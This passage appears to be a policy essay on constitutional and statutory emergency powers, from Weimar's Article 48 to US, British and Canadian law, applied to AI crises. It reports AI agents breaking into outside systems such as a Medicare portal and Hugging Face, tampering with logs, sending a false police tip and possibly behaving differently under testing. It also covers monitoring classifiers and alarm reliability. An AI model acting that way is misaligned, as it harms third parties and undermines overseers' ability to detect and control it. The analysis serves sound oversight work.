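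The Enabling Act of March 1933 was a constitutional amendment, not a measure under Article 48, so it needed a two-thirds majority in the Reichstag. It let Hitler's cabinet make statutes on its own for four years, including ones that departed from the constitution. The government shut out all 81 Communist deputies, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were already in custody or abroad. With Nazi stormtroopers in the building, 444 deputies voted yes and the remaining 94 Social Democrats voted no.

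Those 444 votes were more than two thirds of the full house of 647, so the act would have passed even if every excluded deputy had attended and voted against it. With all deputies present, it would have failed without the 72 votes of the Centre Party, a Catholic party that Hitler won over with promises. But it is hard to call this free consent, and Morsey argues that the Fire Decree had created the conditions for it.

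The Enabling Act had a sunset clause, but the Reichstag, by then entirely Nazi, renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by his own decree in 1943. According to the Bundestag, Germany's present parliament, the Reichstag passed seven of the nearly 1,000 national laws that followed the act.

### Whether Article 48 destroyed the republic

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopaedia entry *Article 48* calls the article fundamental to Hitler's rise to power. Others have blamed the parties, arguing that their failure to form a majority left the president no other way to govern. German historians argued over this in the 1950s. Werner Conze thought parliamentary government had already broken down by 1930 and that Chancellor Brüning was trying to rescue what he could. Karl Dietrich Bracher thought governing by decree itself dissolved the republic.

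Whether the Reichstag could have governed without Article 48 depends a lot on the date. The Reichstag that Hindenburg dissolved in July 1930 could have sat until 1932, and the five parties of the last majority coalition still held 301 of its 491 seats. They had split in March over half a percentage point on unemployment insurance contributions, a dispute that parties can settle if they have to. If eight deputies had changed sides in the July 18 vote, the budget decree would have stood. A chancellor without Article 48 would have had to keep bargaining. The article let Brüning govern without the Social Democrats, and it let deputies oppose painful cuts knowing that the president would impose them anyway.

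By July 1932 Conze's side has the better case. The Nazis and Communists together won 319 of 608 seats, so no majority was possible without one of them. The choice was between decrees, a coalition with Hitler and no functioning government. Even so, Hindenburg had called both elections that produced this deadlock years before they were due.

Ebert's record also makes it difficult to blame the text alone. He had the same powers as Hindenburg, and the republic survived a worse year in 1923. Ebert wanted it to survive, while Hindenburg was a monarchist field marshal whose advisers wanted the Social Democrats out of power. Morsey is more critical of the early decrees, which he thinks helped accustom Germans to a sidelined Reichstag.

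Article 48 did so much damage because the president, who held its emergency powers, could also choose the chancellor and dissolve the Reichstag, the only body able to overrule him. By itself, the article probably could not have ended the republic. Together, these powers let a small circle around President Hindenburg govern for almost three years without a parliamentary majority, and gave Hitler a legal way to jail his opponents within a month of taking office.

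### The emergency constitution of 1968

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, took most of these powers away from the president. The Bundestag elects the chancellor and can remove one only by electing a successor, so parties united only by their opposition to a government cannot bring it down. Legislationline's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) has the text in English with later amendments.

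Article 81 of the Basic Law addresses a problem much like Brüning's. If a chancellor loses a confidence vote in the Bundestag, which then rejects an urgent bill, the bill can still become law with the agreement of the president, the government and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Land governments. Each chancellor can use this procedure for only six months, and a law passed this way cannot amend, repeal or suspend any part of the constitution.

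The Basic Law at first had no rules for war or large-scale disaster. The United States, Britain and France had kept some powers to protect their troops in the country, and would give them up only once West Germany had emergency laws of its own. On May 30, 1968, a coalition of the two largest parties passed the amendments by 384 votes to 100. Instead of one clause for every danger, they wrote several, and each allows only certain responses:

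| Type of emergency | The danger | Who decides | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster (Article 35) | A natural disaster or grave accident | The affected Land, or the federal government if the danger crosses Land borders | Help from other Länder's police, the federal border police and the army |
| Internal emergency (Articles 87a and 91) | An imminent threat to the existence of the state or its free democratic order | A Land or the federal government | Federal command of the police, and soldiers against armed insurgents if the police are too weak |
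| State of tension (Article 80a) | Not defined | Two thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag | Use of defence and civil protection laws written in advance |
| State of defence (Article 115a) | An armed attack on the country, or the imminent threat of one | Two thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, including a majority of its members, with the Bundesrat's consent | Wider federal lawmaking, faster procedure and command of the army by the chancellor |

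The German government can't start a state of defence on its own. If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, the decision passes to the Joint Committee, a reserve parliament of 32 Bundestag members and 16 Bundesrat members (Article 53a). The Bundestag's parties share the 32 Bundestag seats in proportion to their strength, and members of the federal government may not hold any of them. In peacetime the government must keep the committee informed of its plans for a state of defence.

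During a state of defence, the committee can stand in for both chambers only if it finds, by a two-thirds vote, that the Bundestag is unable to meet (Article 115e). It can pass laws but cannot amend or suspend any part of the Basic Law. Its laws lapse no later than six months after the state of defence ends, and the Bundestag can repeal them earlier with the Bundesrat's consent. The two chambers can also end the state of defence at any time.

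Several other clauses prevent a repeat of what Hindenburg and Hitler did. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence, and a term due to expire is extended until six months after the emergency (Article 115h). Postponing an election is serious, but it keeps in place a parliament that can overrule the government. Nobody may impair the Federal Constitutional Court's work, and the Joint Committee can change the law governing the court only as far as the court agrees is necessary to keep it functioning (Article 115g). This protection of the court is close to what Kelsen wanted. The constitution also has no list of basic rights that the government may suspend. A law for the state of defence can delay compensation for seized property and let the authorities hold someone for up to four days if no judge is available, but the rights to free speech and assembly stay in force.

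Many West Germans did not trust these safeguards. Students, trade unionists and writers campaigned against the laws for years, and tens of thousands marched on Bonn on May 11, 1968. They feared a second Article 48. They also had some reason to doubt that the two-thirds rule would protect the minority, because the governing coalition held about nine tenths of the seats and could have reached two thirds without any opposition votes.

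The final text met some of their objections. Article 9 bars the authorities from using emergency measures against strikes over pay and working conditions. Article 20(4) gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. This right is mostly symbolic, since a regime that had overthrown that order would be unlikely to let its courts acquit people for resisting it. No German government has ever declared a state of defence, and the Joint Committee has never had to act as a parliament, so nobody knows how well the design would work in a real emergency.

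### Where an AI crisis would fit

Article 48 as written would have covered a runaway AI model. The president would have called it a threat to public safety and taken the "necessary measures". West Germany deliberately gave up this flexibility in its 1968 emergency rules, which are poorly suited to a domestic AI emergency.

A state of defence requires an attack by armed force. If a foreign government used AI to wreck the power grid and caused as much destruction as bombing would, the Bundestag might treat that as an armed attack. A German company that lost control of its own model would not be an armed attacker. The internal emergency covers threats from within the country, but only if they endanger the state or its democratic order, and it lets the government deploy police and soldiers. They could force their way into a data centre whose owner refused to cooperate, but would be of little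 use in finding copies of stolen model weights.

The disaster clause best fits an AI-run attack on infrastructure. A blackout that shut down hospitals would be a grave accident, and the Federal Constitutional Court has held that an accident can count even when somebody caused it deliberately. The federal government could then direct police across Land borders and send in the army. But this clause too is about personnel and equipment. It doesn't let the government order a developer to suspend a model, and it would be hard to invoke for a model that had escaped but not yet hurt anyone.

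None of the Basic Law's emergency categories really fits a loss of control over AI that has not yet caused damage, so an emergency order would have to rest on ordinary law. This need not be a defect, since Germany fought Covid-19 under an ordinary statute, the Infection Protection Act. In March 2020 the Bundestag amended the act and declared an epidemic emergency, which gave the health minister special powers. It let the declaration lapse in November 2021. The Basic Law already allowed ordinary legislation to restrict movement during an epidemic (Article 11). The minister's new powers were still emergency powers, but people could challenge the restrictions in court, and the federation did not use the state of defence or the Joint Committee.

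The Bundestag could write a similar statute for AI and model its safeguards on those for the state of tension. Under Article 80a, laws that parliament has debated in calm conditions apply only after a two-thirds vote, and the government must withdraw measures taken under them whenever the Bundestag demands it. Unlike the Reichstag in 1930, the Bundestag can make that demand without giving the president grounds to dissolve it.

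A vote might still take too long for a crisis that lasts hours. If Germany is invaded and the authorities cannot decide at once, the Basic Law treats the state of defence as declared from the moment the attack began (Article 115a(4)). Copying this rule for AI would be dangerous because an AI crisis may be harder to see than an invasion. OpenAI's staff, for example, needed more than a week to learn that their agents had broken into Hugging Face. If emergency powers began automatically with an event that nobody could see, the government would in practice decide when the event had happened. It would be safer to let an agency issue a suspension order that expires within days unless the Bundestag extends it.

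## Emergency statutes and the powers already used on AI companies

The most common type of emergency law is an ordinary statute, passed in calm conditions, whose extra powers stay dormant until somebody makes a declaration. Under Germany's Infection Protection Act, for example, special powers applied only once the Bundestag had declared an epidemic. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino call this the legislative model in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), and they point out that established democracies have come to prefer it to emergency clauses in their constitutions. Lawmakers can fit each power to a particular danger and amend it after seeing how officials used it. But they rarely repeal old powers, so these accumulate, and an official in a hurry can use one that the legislature meant for something else, as Roosevelt did when he closed the banks in 1933.

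In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models offline and delayed the public launch of a third without declaring an emergency. Declaring one would have expanded its powers, but by less than one might expect.

### How a declaration works in the United States

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found that four emergencies, the oldest from 1933, were still in force and kept some 470 provisions of law available to the president. The act sets out how a president activates emergency powers in other statutes but grants none itself. The president declares a national emergency, sends the declaration to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He must also name the statutes he intends to use, and he can use only those.

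The act does not define an emergency, and Congress does not vote on whether one exists. The president therefore decides when his own emergency powers begin, which violates Rossiter's conditions. The main check on him is publicity, since anyone can read which powers he has claimed and sue if he exceeds them.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists about 150 statutory powers that can become available when the president declares a national emergency. One lets the president redirect military construction money, which Donald Trump did in 2019 to build a border wall. Only a few of the 150 could plausibly be used on an AI company.

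### What these powers could do to a model in an American data centre

Presidents invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) more often than any other emergency statute. It lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad by blocking dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents have used it mostly for sanctions. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs. President Biden set a partial precedent for AI in August 2023, when he relied on IEEPA to declare an emergency over American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing.

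If foreign hackers were attacking hospitals through accounts at an American AI company, IEEPA would let the president act within hours to ban the company from serving them. He could also forbid cloud firms to do business with foreigners who had stolen model weights. But the act is hard to apply to an American company that has lost control of its own model, because neither the threat nor the property is foreign. The president's lawyers might point to the company's foreign investors, but owning shares in a company is not the same as having an interest in one of its models. They would also still need a foreign source for the threat.

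IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials". Two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too.

Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a national emergency can close radio stations or take them over, but this would not affect a data centre connected by cable. He can close facilities for wire communication only if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. Roosevelt used section 706 in the Second World War, long before the internet, and it is unclear how much of a modern network it covers. In an AI-run attack by a hostile state, a president could probably order carriers to cut the links into a data centre. This would isolate the model and every other customer in the building, but the computers would keep running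 the model. A loss of control at an American company, with no enemy involved, would not meet the condition for using the wire power.

Export controls no longer depend on a declared emergency. After the previous export statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force for 17 years by declaring an emergency under IEEPA and renewing it. Congress passed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send technology abroad or to share it with a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export". Commerce can therefore make it a crime to send model weights to another country without a licence. The act gives it no evident power to stop an American company from training a model or Americans from using one.

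None of these laws clearly authorizes the president to order an American company to switch off its own model. Neither does the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to get companies to make things.

### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

British ministers would have such a power, at least over computers in Britain. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, as well as war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to communications, health services, or supplies of money or energy. Once the tests below are met, the government can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could do, including confiscating property without compensation.

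- The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen.
- The regulations must be necessary to deal with it, and the need must be urgent.
- Existing law must be too slow or too weak.
- Each provision must be proportionate to the part of the emergency it addresses.

Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and in any case after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Parliament can also amend them. The regulations cannot ban strikes, introduce conscription or change the Human Rights Act.

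An escaped model that was about to disable the power grid would very likely qualify as an emergency under British law. Ministers could order a British data centre to shut down the same day and ask for Parliament's approval within days, but they could not use these powers on a model running in Virginia.

No British government has used the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. During Covid-19, ministers relied instead on a 1984 public health act and on the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in under a week. They argued that the 2004 act was for emergencies that left no time to legislate. This was a sensible reading of the urgency test, but it also let them avoid regulations that Parliament could have amended and would have had to approve again every month.

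### Canada's Emergencies Act and the 2022 protests

Canada has used its Emergencies Act, and courts have ruled on that use. The act, passed in 1988, replaced the War Measures Act, under which the government had detained hundreds of people without charge during a separatist crisis in Quebec in 1970. The newer act covers four kinds of emergency (public welfare, public order, international and war) and gives the government different powers in each. A national emergency must be urgent, critical and temporary, and no other Canadian law can be enough to deal with it effectively.

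On February 14, 2022, Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency, the first use of Canada's Emergencies Act. Truckers and others protesting against Covid-19 rules had blocked several border crossings and, for more than two weeks, central Ottawa. The government's emergency orders banned some public gatherings, let officials compel tow-truck companies to remove vehicles, and required banks to freeze, without a court order, the accounts of people involved. Banks froze about 280 accounts. Police cleared central Ottawa between February 18 and 20. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151 on February 21, and the government revoked it two days later, while the Senate was still debating it.

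The act requires a public inquiry after every use. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led this one, reluctantly concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, and said that reasonable people could disagree. In January 2024 Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that it had not. A public order emergency requires a threat of serious violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose, and Mosley held that economic disruption was not enough. The best evidence of violence was a cache of weapons at Coutts, a border crossing in Alberta, which police had dealt with under ordinary criminal law. He also found that the orders had violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in January 2026, almost four years after the nine-day emergency.

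Canada's safeguards did not stop the government from declaring an emergency that courts later found unlawful, but they did force it to state its reasons against a written test, so a court could identify which part of the test it had failed. A similar lawsuit would be much harder in the United States because the National Emergencies Act sets no such test.

A runaway AI model would probably not be a public order emergency in Canada, because it need not have a political purpose. It fits better as a public welfare emergency, which covers accidents that endanger life or property. In such an emergency, the government can requisition property and direct people to provide essential services.

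### Executive Order 14409 and the letter to Anthropic

The Trump administration's first major step of 2026, Executive Order 14409, was meant to be voluntary. Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It declares no emergency and cites only the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general as its authority. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, after which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer would choose together.

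Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Licensing was a sensitive issue. Trump had shelved an order in May, and Lawfare reported a worry that "voluntary" review could become de facto licensing and give China the lead.

Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department ten days after the order, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Such a letter notifies one company that it needs an export licence for something specific. This one covered the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and all foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter.

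Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the 2018 act on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that foreign military intelligence might use. Both uses were new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using software over the cloud is not an export. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that at least some members thought it lacked that power. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter also covered Canadians and Germans.

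The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, but the letter contained no details that would let an outsider check whether it had.

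Congress was not much better informed. Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) shows that they had pieced together the legal basis from public accounts and conversations with experts. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities.

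Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required for this kind of letter (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

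By then the restrictions were over. A second letter on June 26 had let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter also recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases for both models, but gave no details. Lutnick later withdrew the controls entirely in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

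### The unpublished review framework

OpenAI was the next company affected. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and described this as the first American frontier model launched under a government-managed access list. An unnamed AI executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime".

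The agencies reportedly finished their voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the framework, the Anthropic letter and the GPT-5.6 delay together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Two months later the text was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

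The GPT-5.6 episode also shows that officials reviewing which customers can use a model can miss a more serious danger inside the company that built it. Conner cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch. That same day, agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, regained internet access.

### The SI Force

On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in the executive branch, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The administration also added a set of public promises that month, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with four points on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach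 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the commitments "morally binding", which describes their legal status fairly well.

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, deals with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

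The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a schedule (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. All of these steps remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

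### Whether informal pressure is less legitimate than a declared emergency

These measures differ a good deal in how open they are to challenge.

| Measure | Is the text public? | How someone could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared national emergency | Yes, including the statutes the president will use | Sue over whether those statutes permit the action, or persuade Congress to end the emergency |
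| Letter to Anthropic | Reporters saw copies, and Congress relied on public accounts | Sue on narrow grounds |
| Review framework | No | No clear way, because companies take part by agreement |
| SI Force commitments | Yes | No binding order to challenge |

The grounds for suing over the letter are narrow because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory authority. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on the second ground, according to Mayer Brown. After Lutnick withdrew the controls, the government could argue that a court had nothing left to stop.

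The framework is harder still to challenge in court, because a company that agrees to delay a model has received no order, and its customers have even weaker grounds to sue. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech, but an AI company would have to prove the threat while waiting for the same officials to review its next model.

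The administration says it prefers cooperation to regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president made this argument when the accord was announced, and Executive Order 14409 presents light regulation as a reason for America's lead in AI. Kessler told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. There are also good practical arguments for this approach. Commerce could act the same evening it decided there was a danger, without waiting for Congress. Publishing the details of a security flaw might have helped attackers. The restrictions on Anthropic ended in 18 days, whereas many declared emergencies have lasted for years.

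This is a reasonable defence of the letter if the danger was as serious as officials believed. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it is a weak defence of keeping the framework unpublished. By October the government had still not published which models it reviews, who decides or how long a decision takes. An emergency does not explain this, because the government could publish these details and keep its hacking tests classified.

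The cooperation was also not fully voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government would get the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes the approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Such a system allows favouritism that would be hard to detect. In Conner's example, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

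A declared emergency would have been more legitimate than the framework because the president would have had to name his powers in public, and Congress would have had something specific to repeal. The difference is smaller than the name implies, since a president can declare an emergency alone and for almost any reason. The SI Force commitments raise less concern because the companies that signed them and the public can both read them, but they would be of little use if a model escaped.

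Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, now before Congress, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Members of Congress who oppose that requirement could vote against the bill, but they have not been able to vote against the administration's framework.

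## Recognising the emergency: evidence and false alarms

The June 2026 order against Anthropic may have been a response to a false alarm. In July, the government received no warning while OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. Clearer emergency powers would not have solved either problem, because governments get most of their information about an AI model from the company that built it.

### From a model's behaviour to an official's finding

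Before an official can use an emergency power over a model, the developer's monitoring has to detect what the model did, and someone at the company has to recognise that it matters. The company then has to tell the government, whose technical staff have to check the account before the official can make the finding that the law requires. Evidence can get stuck or distorted at any of these steps, even if no one lies.

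Monitoring works best when the developer knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Finding incidents in old records is harder. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August only because they were gathering records to share with the research group METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review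 the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reviewing that many transcripts probably requires a model, which makes the result only as reliable as that model.

A company can also know about an incident and not disclose it. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site until Reuters reported it, although employees said they had known for weeks. Disclosure can delay a product launch, worry customers and invite lawsuits, so managers have reasons to wait until they are certain.

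Once a report arrives, the government may have few people who can assess it. RAND, an American research organisation, ran four crisis exercises in 2025 with current and former officials and policy analysts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many participants noted that AI talent is concentrated in private companies and that the government might need the labs' help to analyse a rogue model. The lab with the most relevant knowledge might be the one whose model had escaped, which would give it an interest in the finding. The official who decides whether there is an emergency also has interests, because declaring one can make the official look decisive but can also draw attention to an earlier failure.

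### How late governments have heard

The best-documented delay is in Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in a timeline.

The agent had been researching medical spending. Early on June 19 it tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of past agent runs. On September 10 OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office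 and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The prime minister's office learned of the agent's actions 92 days after they happened. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI did not know about them, for at least 29 it knew but had not told Australia, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and the way the company had given notice. His complaint about the public mailbox was fair, but a government that wants urgent warnings should also give developers a phone number that someone answers at night. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*,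 adds that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model instructed to invent and carry out sample tasks on random webpages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until then because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on October 9. By then it had briefed the White House on the cases that involved American government agencies.

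Neither incident was close to an acute AI crisis, but with similar delays, officials might not learn of such a crisis until it was over.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, was much faster when its own tests went wrong. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour of discovering the activity, which it dates to July 28. AISI published its *Incident Report* on August 4. AISI had an easier job than OpenAI because it was watching a single test rather than searching through billions of old runs.

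Legal duties to report would shorten only part of these delays. California's 15-day limit drops to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Both sets of time limits run from when the company learns of the incident. A similar rule in Australia could have brought the Medicare report forward from September to August, but not to June. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, points out that the Californian and European texts both refer to "loss of control", although policymakers have no shared understanding of what that term means.

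### Why most alarms would be false

Faster reporting would also bring the government more false alarms. Suppose an acute AI crisis occurs in one week out of 1,000, or about once in 19 years. An alarm catches 90% of crises and sounds falsely in 2% of other weeks, which is about once a year. Over 1,000 weeks it will sound for a real crisis 0.9 times on average, and for nothing 0.02 × 999 = 19.98 times. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

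0.9 / (0.9 + 19.98) ≈ 4.3%.

An official who knows only that the alarm catches 90% of crises could easily think that, when it sounds, there is a 90% chance of a crisis. The figures are invented, but the result depends mostly on crises being rare. Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. If crises came ten times as often, 31% of the same alarm's warnings would be correct. Anthropic's search had a far lower hit rate. Its first scan was deliberately broad and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which led to the four break-ins the company already knew about and no others as serious.

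A second check helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that it does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it is as accurate as the first alarm, and the government acts only when both agree:

| Checks required | Crises caught | False alarms in 1,000 weeks | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 20 | 4% |
| Two, independent | 81% | 0.4 | 67% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81% | 10 | 7.5% |

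The last row is the likely result if a government team reads only the logs and summaries the developer has chosen. The second check also misses some real crises, and it takes time.

The invented figures from the cost-of-delay example illustrate the cost of that time. Under the fast threat, which has a 50% chance each day of becoming irreversible, acting on the first alarm has an expected cost of about $2.9 billion. Waiting 12 hours for an independent check lowers that to about $1.7 billion, even if every crisis that the check misses ends in the full loss. The check is worth waiting for if it takes less than about 33 hours. If the threat had a 50% chance of becoming irreversible every hour, the limit would be about 80 minutes, and few governments could assemble a second team in that time.

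Steps that are reversible and do little harm if mistaken don't have to wait for the second check. When Anthropic's classifier is wrong, it wastes one task. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed a much broader measure, an automatic off-switch for every advanced AI system that only a person could reset. At the error rate above, the switch would shut a model down for no reason about once a year. That would be tolerable in a developer's test but not in a hospital that relied on the model. People who have experienced several false alarms may also ignore a real one.

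### What should count as a trigger

As a trigger for emergency powers, harm that has already happened is the easiest to verify and the hardest to fake, but it comes late. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and defines an AI catastrophe as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. A law that used this definition as its trigger would make the government wait for a disaster before acting, and would not have covered the July incident at any stage.

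A legislature could instead use a measured capability as the trigger, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks. This can be precise and known in advance, but it shows what a model could do rather than what it is doing. On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, describing an authorised test, said that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the remark spread online as news of a real breach until a journalist who had quoted it supplied the context on June 21. A law with a capability trigger could likewise treat a successful test as an attack. The trigger can also miss a dangerous model, because models may behave differently when tested and developers have an incentive to keep scores just below the threshold.

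Experts could identify imminent danger in time to prevent harm and consider whether the model was contained, but they may reasonably disagree. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven indicators of loss of control, including deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. The signs of level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a controlled test, but they tampered with logs and damaged another company's security. One expert could put the incident at level 1 and another at level 4, and an official who wanted a particular answer could choose the expert who would give it.

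A legislative vote has the strongest claim to democratic legitimacy, but it adds little evidence, since members mostly depend on what the executive tells them. Canada's House of Commons confirmed the 2022 emergency declaration, which courts later found unlawful. A vote can also fail for partisan reasons when the danger is real. It seems better suited to deciding whether to continue an emergency order than whether to issue one.

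For the first few days, the best trigger is probably an expert finding tied to something observable, such as a model running outside its test environment that its developer can't stop. Most of the trigger wording in the bills now before Congress is looser. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* calls phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" standards of judgment rather than measurements.

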